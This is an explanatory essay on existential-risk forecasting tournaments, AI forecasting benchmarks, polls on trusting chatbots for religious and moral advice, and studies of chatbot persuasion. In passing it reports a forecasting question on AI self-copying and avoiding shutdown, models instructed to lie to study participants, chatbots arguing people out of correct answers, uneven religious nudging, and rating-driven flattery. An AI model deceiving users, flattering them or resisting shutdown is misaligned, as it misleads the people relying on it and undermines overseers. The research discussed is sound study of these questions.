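The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the others' forecasts. At every stage participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them, and together they wrote more than five million words.

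The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. For questions about the distant future, they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. This scoring gives forecasters a reason to consider each other's arguments. But if both groups share a mistake, it rewards the people who predict that mistake most accurately.

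"Extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
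| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

The figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects. The last row suggests that specialists don't exaggerate every danger, or at least no more than superforecasters do. The two groups agreed when people could start from geological and astronomical records, and disagreed when there were no such records.

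Neither group was a random sample. About 42 per cent of the specialists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction. Karger mentioned three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Without them, the superforecasters who took part may have looked more worried than superforecasters in general.

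It is also unclear how much these small percentages mean. The organisers put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median was 5 per cent for extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. When the same people were shown the true probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million respectively. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Specialists and superforecasters have more practice with numbers, but as of 2024 Karger's team had not yet tested whether such examples would change their answers too.

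### Why months of argument changed so little

Among AI specialists, the median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent during the tournament. Among superforecasters, it fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap more than halved, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, because news about AI safety might have reassured the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

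The format explains some of this. Participants typed comments to mostly anonymous teammates, and one complained that he had forgotten the question by the time he got a reply. A reader of the announcement noted that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he said he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for another round of hype. He said he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

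Some participants also appealed to authority. Karger recalled a specialist who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two made no progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried a better format with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Participants hardly changed their estimates, although they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, Karger thought, understood one another's arguments by the end.

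They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. Even the best question could be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk to about 1 per cent, but they thought it had only a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2030.

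Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the sceptics put the risk from AI at 30 per cent and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. People who give very different forecasts for 2100 may therefore agree that the danger is real but disagree about how urgent it is.

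Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. It would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners looking for clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. In support, Karger and colleagues report that participants who strongly believed in the danger from AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried others were.

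Another, more charitable explanation is that each group had a reason to see itself as the authority, the specialists because they knew the subject and the superforecasters because they had a record of good forecasts. To change their forecasts much, superforecasters would have had to accept that knowledge of AI mattered more than such a record, or specialists would have had to accept the reverse. The tournament could not settle which mattered more, since no one had a record of forecasting extinction.

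Outsiders faced the same choice. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. After reading the results, he lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent, still far above either median. He treated the forecasts as one reason among others, as the total evidence view recommends, and gave them less weight because he found the sceptics' arguments poor. He admitted that he wished people who don't believe in vaccines would defer to experts more than he had.

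### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

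Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school mathematicians.

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
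| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists came closer every time. The four results are far from independent, because language models that are better than expected at mathematics are likely to be better than expected at other tests too. If all four reflect a single surprise, the evidence may favour the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by closer to 3 or 4 to 1, as the largest single ratios do. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would hold only if the results were independent.

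On climate technology, the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have been more accurate about AI partly because optimism about technology happened to be right in that field.

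These results didn't help settle the larger dispute, because the people who forecast best didn't agree about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Karger had expected this, because people who disagreed about the danger from AI had made similar forecasts for the next few years. If two theories make the same predictions up to 2025, what happens by then is not evidence for one over the other.

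### Whether the skill carries over

The best evidence that forecasters can predict further ahead comes from Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change over the same periods. By 2022 all the answers were known. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate on the nuclear question, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants. When the specialists said that a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so their advantage didn't come just from predicting proliferation more often.

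On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each additional year. Tetlock and colleagues observe that accuracy held up better over time on the topic where expertise also helped with shorter forecasts. This gives some reason to think that a short-run advantage can last into the long run.

The study is small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only four of the first group counted as proliferation specialists. Tetlock had also chosen questions that forecasters had a fair chance of getting right. Nuclear programmes take years and leave traces, and several countries had already built a bomb, whereas there is no earlier case of an AI system causing human extinction.

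Superforecasters have other advantages that might carry over to forecasting extinction. They are used to thinking in probabilities, and they start from how often similar things have happened, so vivid stories are less likely to sway them. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Specialists may have chosen their field because the risk frightened them, and their careers benefit if others fear it too.

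However, starting from past frequencies works only if there is a suitable past. The four AI results suggest how this approach can go wrong when a field speeds up. Karger similarly argued that specialists may be the only people to notice when a technology has stopped behaving as it used to. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since they could be both too high or both too low.

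Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence of which group was right, just as a century without a leak at Onkalo would be weak evidence of which expert was right. It would favour the superforecasters' 1 per cent estimate of extinction risk over the specialists' 6 per cent by only about 1.05 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.94). Nor will anyone ever have a track record on such questions, because that would take well over a hundred answers. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

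Reciprocal scoring was meant to provide such a stand-in. The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, which might be a reason to side with the optimists. But superforecasters earned their higher scores mainly by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Many of them had discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may reflect how well they knew their colleagues.

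Karger advised trying both numbers. If a policy makes sense at a 3 per cent risk of extinction from AI and also at 0.38 per cent, a government doesn't need to decide which group to believe, just as the authorities in L'Aquila could have opened shelters without knowing which earthquake estimate was right. A government has to choose between the groups only when a policy makes sense at one figure but not the other, and the scores do little to help it choose.

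### Machines that forecast

Since the tournament, language models have begun to compete with people at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which models answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in about a year if the trend continued.

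People and programs also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. In the summer of 2025, a system built by Mantic, a British company, came eighth among more than 500 entrants. The system divides a question among several language models, which search for news, review past cases and work through scenarios. A high place in one season is partly luck, since a cup has only a few dozen questions and many concern related events.

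A program can answer thousands of questions in a day, so its track record grows as fast as the outcomes become known, whereas a person may need years to build one. But developers replace their models every few months, and the old model's record doesn't carry over to the new one. Forecasts about 2100 also can't be scored any sooner, however quickly a program makes them.

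## Chatbots consulted on faith and morals

People ask chatbots, which are language models they can talk to, whether God will forgive them or whether they ought to leave their husbands. Researchers can't check the answers against later events, as they can with a forecasting program's predictions. Pollsters have begun to measure how far people trust these answers.

### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

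The most detailed figures on religious advice come from Barna, an American company that studies faith and culture. In November 2025 it surveyed 1,514 US adults online. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30 per cent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34 per cent agreed and 60 per cent disagreed.

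The wording makes these figures look more impressive than they are. They combine people who agreed "strongly" with people who agreed "somewhat", as Christianity Daily points out. The statement also compares AI with pastors, so someone who thinks little of both can agree with it. In December 2025 only 27 per cent of Americans rated the clergy's honesty and ethics as high or very high, the lowest share in about fifty years of Gallup polls, according to The Christian Post's *Americans rank clergy at record low in honesty and ethics ratings*.

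Barna found that about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the previous month, while 48 per cent would at least somewhat trust its advice on growing spiritually. But 83 per cent worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72 per cent worried that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. In a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors, only 12 per cent said they would at least somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually.

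Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025) can be reconciled with Barna's poll, although it found that 73 per cent of Americans thought AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God. If the same people had answered both polls, as few as 3 per cent could have held both opinions (73 + 30 − 100). Someone could also hold both consistently by thinking that neither a machine nor a pastor should come between a believer and God.

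Pollsters in other countries have asked about trust in chatbots in general. When Ipsos added chatbots to its list of professions in 2026, 23 per cent of people called them trustworthy and 40 per cent called them untrustworthy, a net score of −17. The clergy's net score was −11, according to Business Today's *From doctors to influencers, here’s who people trust most and least* (2026). Infobae's *Los peruanos confían más en el ChatGPT o influencers que en sus* (2026) reports that in Peru 29 per cent trusted the clergy, 28 per cent trusted chatbots and 16 per cent trusted judges.

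It is hard to know what respondents had in mind. An earlier edition, Ipsos (2024), showed respondents a list of "different types of people" and asked whether each was trustworthy in their country. If the later survey kept that wording, it asked people to judge a computer program as a type of person, without specifying what they might trust it to do. A Peruvian who distrusts judges is probably thinking of bribes, while one who distrusts chatbots may be thinking of wrong answers.

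In American polls, the share of people who say they trust AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI, and 21 per cent answered most or almost all of the time. A month earlier, YouGov (2026) had asked how much people trusted AI, and 35 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount. People seem to trust the chatbot they use themselves even more. In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than "their AI chatbots". Americans similarly trust their own doctor more than the country's health institutions.

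Quinnipiac also found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026, while trust in AI hardly changed. In the 2026 poll, 20 per cent had used it for medical advice and 15 per cent for personal advice. Using a chatbot without trusting it can be sensible. A person who expects it to be right only some of the time can still use it to find a Bible passage, because she can look the passage up, but she can't check its opinion on whether her dead brother is in heaven.

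Quinnipiac then asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the tool alone, and 81 per cent wanted both the tool and a human. If that 81 per cent meant they would weigh the two opinions, most Americans hold something like the total evidence view, at least about machines.

### What religious bodies have said

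Religious bodies have mostly commented on AI in general, and seldom on whether a believer may ask a chatbot for guidance. The Vatican came close to addressing this in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025. The note warns people against turning to AI in search of meaning and calls it idolatry to substitute a human creation for God. It also holds that only human beings can be moral agents. American evangelical leaders took a similar position in a 2019 statement of principles, which rejected assigning moral agency to technology.

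The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints decided in 2024 that its own use of AI should "support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children. Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, has since argued that AI should portray every faith accurately and respectfully, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*. In arguing this, he assumes that people will keep asking chatbots about religion.

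Other churches have experimented with AI. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) mentions an art installation in a Swiss chapel that included an "AI Jesus", and describes churches and faith groups as "uncertain" about AI. A Lifeway Research survey reported by Christianity Daily found that 44 per cent of American Protestants approved of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43 per cent were opposed.

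Greater accuracy would address Gong's concern but not the Vatican's. Catholics who want to know what the Church teaches about divorce can reasonably ask any accurate source and check the answer against the published text. But a chatbot that quoted the catechism perfectly still could not absolve anyone, because it is not a priest.

### Whether people think chatbots know right from wrong

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues tested how people rate a machine's moral advice. In one study, Americans preferred a language model's explanations of moral judgements to those written by a representative sample of other Americans. In another, they rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame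 Anthony Appiah.

These ratings measure how expert the advice seemed, as the paper's title indicates. The raters were members of the public, and nobody had an answer key for the dilemmas, so a rater who marked advice as "correct" was reporting that she agreed with it or found it well argued. Goldman had warned that novices can mistake fluency for knowledge. Chatbots call for further caution because developers train them on people's ratings of answers, which rewards advice that pleases raters whether or not it is good.

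In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed each of their American participants one of these answers. The participants' own judgements tended to follow it, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, but 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it.

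Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had ChatGPT argue against people's judgements. Their 130 participants in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, considered two versions of the same choice. In one, they could pull a switch so that a runaway trolley would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. After each answer, participants read ChatGPT's argument for the opposite view and judged again. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement on the switch and 37 per cent on the footbridge.

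People who had been unsure, or had found the question hard, were more likely to change their minds. Neither general trust in AI nor experience of using it made a measurable difference, so polls about trust may be a poor guide to who will be persuaded. In the footbridge case, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were especially likely to adopt the chatbot's position.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the chatbot. It had no group that read the same argument from a human, and none that answered the question twice without reading an argument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. Changing one's mind after reading an argument also isn't necessarily deference. Participants deferred if they gave in because the text sounded clever, but not if they followed the reasons and found them convincing, which is what philosophers usually want people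 to do.

Reversing a judgement was not evidence that a participant had moved closer to the truth, because ChatGPT argued against whatever each participant had said. It argued for the sacrifice to some people and against it to others, so if the dilemma has a right answer, ChatGPT persuaded some of them to abandon it.

### Should anyone defer on a moral question?

Many philosophers find it odd to defer on moral questions, even to a human adviser. This is clearest when a person knows all the relevant facts and still adopts someone else's moral verdict. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

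Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. Eleanor couldn't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether eating an oyster is wrong too. Hills also thinks that acting well involves acting for the right reasons, which Eleanor can't do because she doesn't have those reasons.

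David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that a person's moral mistakes harm other people. He imagines someone who tends to support wars at first and regret it later, and whose friend judges wars better from the start. If this person is right about 60 per cent of wars and the friend about 80 per cent, deferring to the friend halves the person's mistakes. If the person insists on working it out alone, they gain moral understanding by putting strangers at greater risk. Lackey's example of the woman who knows she is bad at recognising sexism works in the same way.

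Both arguments are persuasive because Hills describes what a morally admirable person would be like, while Enoch describes what to do when one's own judgement is poor and a decision is due. But Enoch's argument depends on knowing that a friend's judgement is better, and Sarah McGrath explained in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) why that is hard to establish. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but to check a moral adviser they have to use their own moral judgement, which is what they hoped to improve on. Nguyen calls morality a probable cognitive island for much the same reason.

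People can assess a friend's moral judgement from years of watching how he treats others and from arguments in which they later came to agree with him. That record is weak evidence, because it depends on their own later judgement. A chatbot's user has only conversations to go on, and the studies by Krügel and Tamura show that a chatbot can argue either side. A chatbot may be most useful for giving Eleanor the reasons she lacked, since it will explain the case for and against eating meat for as long as she likes. Hills has no objection if Eleanor follows those reasons and makes up her own mind.

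Requests for advice usually mix moral questions with factual ones. A man who asks whether to put his mother in a nursing home also needs to know how dementia progresses and what homes cost. He can rely on a better-informed source for those facts and still decide for himself what he owes her.

### How chatbots treat different religions

Users who want a religious answer often don't get one unless they ask for it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports tests by a group of universities in which people thought religion was relevant to answers about grief and loss 59 per cent of the time, but language models mentioned it only 16 per cent of the time. On ethical questions, such as whether to lie to a friend, the figures were 45 and 5 per cent. A chatbot that never mentions God to a grieving Catholic treats the secular answer as the normal one, even though it has not taken a position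 on religion.

When users do raise religion, chatbots' advice depends on which religion. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, 2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one faith all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the models' thoughts. The 14 groups covered, including atheists and agnostics, gave 182 possible changes from one group to another and 3,640 answers. A separate run of the language model GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement).

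No model openly urged anyone to convert, but on average the models encouraged people to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and discouraged them from leaving. They did the reverse for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage any change, while most others tended to encourage whatever the user was considering. xAI's Grok 4.20 treated the religions least equally.

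Israelsen and colleagues measured this inequality with the following formula:

asymmetry = average over all religions of |J − L|

J is a model's average score when the user wants to join a religion, and L is its average score when the user wants to leave it. A faith with a J of 5.5 and an L of 3 contributes 2.5. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, random variation would give even an impartial model a score above zero. Each average covers 13 answers, so if the scores varied at random by about one point, chance alone would produce an asymmetry of about 0.3. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but chance can't explain why the same religions kept coming out ahead when the test was repeated and the question was reworded.

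The scoring is reasonably reliable. Six people independently rated 28 of the answers, and GPT 5.4's scores were within a point of their consensus 88 per cent of the time. But GPT 5.4 was also one of the models tested, and it rated some of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as more encouraging than people did. Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saints, one of the 14 groups. They published their data, so others can check it for bias.

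Unequal treatment isn't necessarily unfair, as Israelsen and colleagues stress. Some religions don't accept new members, and a good adviser would mention that. But a Catholic who asks her priest about becoming a Sikh knows that he favours Catholicism and can allow for it. A chatbot's user has no such warning about its leanings, and a different chatbot may nudge someone with the same question the other way.

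### Whom the models believe

Guan tested whom language models themselves trust about things that nobody can check. The six models were older than the newest ones Israelsen and colleagues used. Guan had each model answer both as itself and as a participant in the original human experiments, and supplied that participant's age, country, religiosity and other details.

The first study repeated the test in which people gave a physicist more credit than a guru for the same New Age nonsense. The models rated the guru higher in ten of twelve comparisons and the two about equally in the others. Guan then rewrote the nonsense in the vocabulary of physics. The guru's ratings fell in every comparison, by 0.4 to 4.6 points on the seven-point scale, and the models rated the physicist higher in ten of the twelve.

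The models had apparently matched the speaker to the subject. In one way this is more careful than giving the physicist credit outside his field, as people did. But attributing nonsense to a guru doesn't make it truer, and two of the models rated statements at least 4 out of 7 when the guru made them and 1 when the scientist did. The study used only two statements of each kind, too few to show how general the pattern is.

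The second study repeated Davoodi and Lombrozo's test of how people react when a trusted expert calls the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". People had expected to lose some confidence even in a religious belief, but when models played those same people, their confidence ratings hardly changed (by between −0.25 and +0.09 points). For scientific beliefs, the models lost about as much confidence as people did, or more. When the models answered as themselves, they initially rated the religious beliefs at only 2.1 to 3.4 points out of 7. The models seem to have portrayed believers as more resistant to doubt than they are, which is a reason not to use models in place of real people in surveys about faith.

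The third study comes closest to the problem of choosing an adviser under deep uncertainty. Guan invented a village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river level every week for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Coin tosses would match the better record only about once in 5,000 attempts. One of the men then attributed an event in the village, such as a recurring fever, to either a natural cause (conditions in the goat pens) or a spiritual one (spirits of the burial ground). The table shows how many more points out of 100 a claim received when the better forecaster made it than when the other man did. In the last two columns, the model answered as a lifelong resident of a village that believes in spirits.

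| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as villager | Spiritual cause, as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
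| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

For five of the six models, a good record on the river made a person's claims about goat pens more credible, but hardly affected the credibility of claims about spirits. The models may have rated spirits as so implausible that no witness could raise the rating. The villager's answers provide a test, because in that role the models gave spiritual claims between 26 and 63 points before anyone endorsed them. Four of the five still gave the better forecaster much less extra credit on spirits than on natural causes. The fifth, Qwen, gave him slightly more on spirits, so implausibility probably was the explanation for that model.

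Every model also gave the forecaster's record less weight on natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points, when he credited his forecasts to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, even though they were just as accurate. Two models reduced the weight about as much when he credited intuition, so they may have been penalising him for having no method that anyone could check.

It is reasonable to doubt that a man who can predict a river knows what causes fevers, and even more reasonable to doubt that he knows about ghosts. DeepSeek's answers were less cautious when the questions went beyond the village. When Guan asked about real religious claims, such as those about God and the afterlife, DeepSeek rated them 31.5 points higher if the better river forecaster endorsed them.

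## An AI adviser that was always wrong

Guan told language models how often each of the two villagers had been right about the river, but people who consult a chatbot usually have to work out its record for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this, using advisers that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never.

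### Thirty puzzles and five conversations

Participants first answered thirty questions, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in the pool and drops it into the water. The level goes down, because a rock in the canoe displaces its own weight of water, while a sunken rock displaces only its own volume. In a trial run with 90 students, only 19 per cent got this right. The students averaged 47 per cent over all thirty questions, slightly below chance.

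Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and gave it permission to lie. The consent form told participants that the study involved some deception, and the instructions warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows the share of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

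| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 US adults) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
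| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, people followed the adviser with a perfect record significantly more often than the one that had always been wrong. The adviser with a mixed record fell in between, but did not differ reliably from either. Even after four errors in a row, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 61 per cent of people on the fifth question, about which they had felt unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, so the adviser still had some influence.

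When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who notices can pick the other answer. Most participants relied on the adviser's answers instead, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

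In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. But about 90 per cent of people followed each adviser, which left little room for a difference to show. The third experiment therefore made the test harder by using as its fifth question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The adviser now always had to talk people out of a right answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two experiments had taken place at different times.

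With feedback, 67 per cent followed the adviser that had been right so far and 21 per cent followed the one that had been wrong. The gap was highly significant, and the 21 per cent was not reliably above chance. Without feedback, 48 per cent followed the adviser that had been wrong every time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that had been right.

This last difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, and the true difference could be anything from 30 points in the bad adviser's favour to 10 points in the good one's. The result does show that people learned far less without feedback than with it, since feedback produced a 46-point gap.

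The 67 per cent who gave up a right answer may have reasoned well. When participants were at least 90 per cent confident, they were wrong 45 per cent of the time, and their adviser had just been right four times out of four. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, the chance of a fifth success is five in six, or odds of 5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the participant's own odds of being wrong (45 to 55) gives about 4 to 1 in the adviser's favour.

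### Why people learned so little without it

People without feedback noticed some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was true and 48 per cent if it was false. Yet on the fifth question, they followed the adviser at least as often if it had told them four falsehoods as if it had told them none. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

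The choice of questions also made learning difficult. Someone who can't look up the answers can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with her. If she is right a share c of the time, the adviser is right a share a of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then with two possible answers:

chance of agreement = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time. She will agree on 74 per cent of questions with an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, but on only 26 per cent with one that is right 10 per cent of the time. If she is right half the time, she will agree with every adviser on half the questions, however accurate it is. Participants in these experiments were right about half the time. The researchers also made every adviser agree with them in exactly two of the first four conversations.

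People did better in earlier research. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants for the dates of historical events and found that they could recognise poor advisers without feedback. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded will doubt an adviser who dates its constitution to 1450. People can use their own knowledge to judge an adviser, but only on subjects they know something about.

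### Hints, arguments and the truth

Half the participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint that stated the answer without any argument. Hints persuaded 17 per cent of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. On the main measure, an adviser's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. People seem to have learned how far to rely on the adviser mainly from how often it had been right, and talking to it seems to have added little trust. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 16 per cent of people with a hint and three times as many, 48 per cent, with a conversation.

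True claims had an advantage only when listeners were confident and could discuss them. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with a participant who couldn't tell from its record whether it was right this time. The model persuaded participants 81 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. They estimate that the advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50 per cent confident and 17 points for people who had been 90 per cent confident. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it fits the other results. People usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they have little to test an argument against.

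### Machines compared with people

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online consulted either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Across the five conversations, those who consulted the AI ended up with its answer 83 per cent of the time, and those who consulted a person ended up with that person's answer 65 per cent of the time, a highly significant difference. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent.

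The human advisers were members of the public who knew no more than the people they advised, so this is not evidence that people prefer a machine to an expert. About half the time, the human advisers had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for the model. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A good record also helped them little, as the table shows, perhaps because their explanations made their right answers look like luck.

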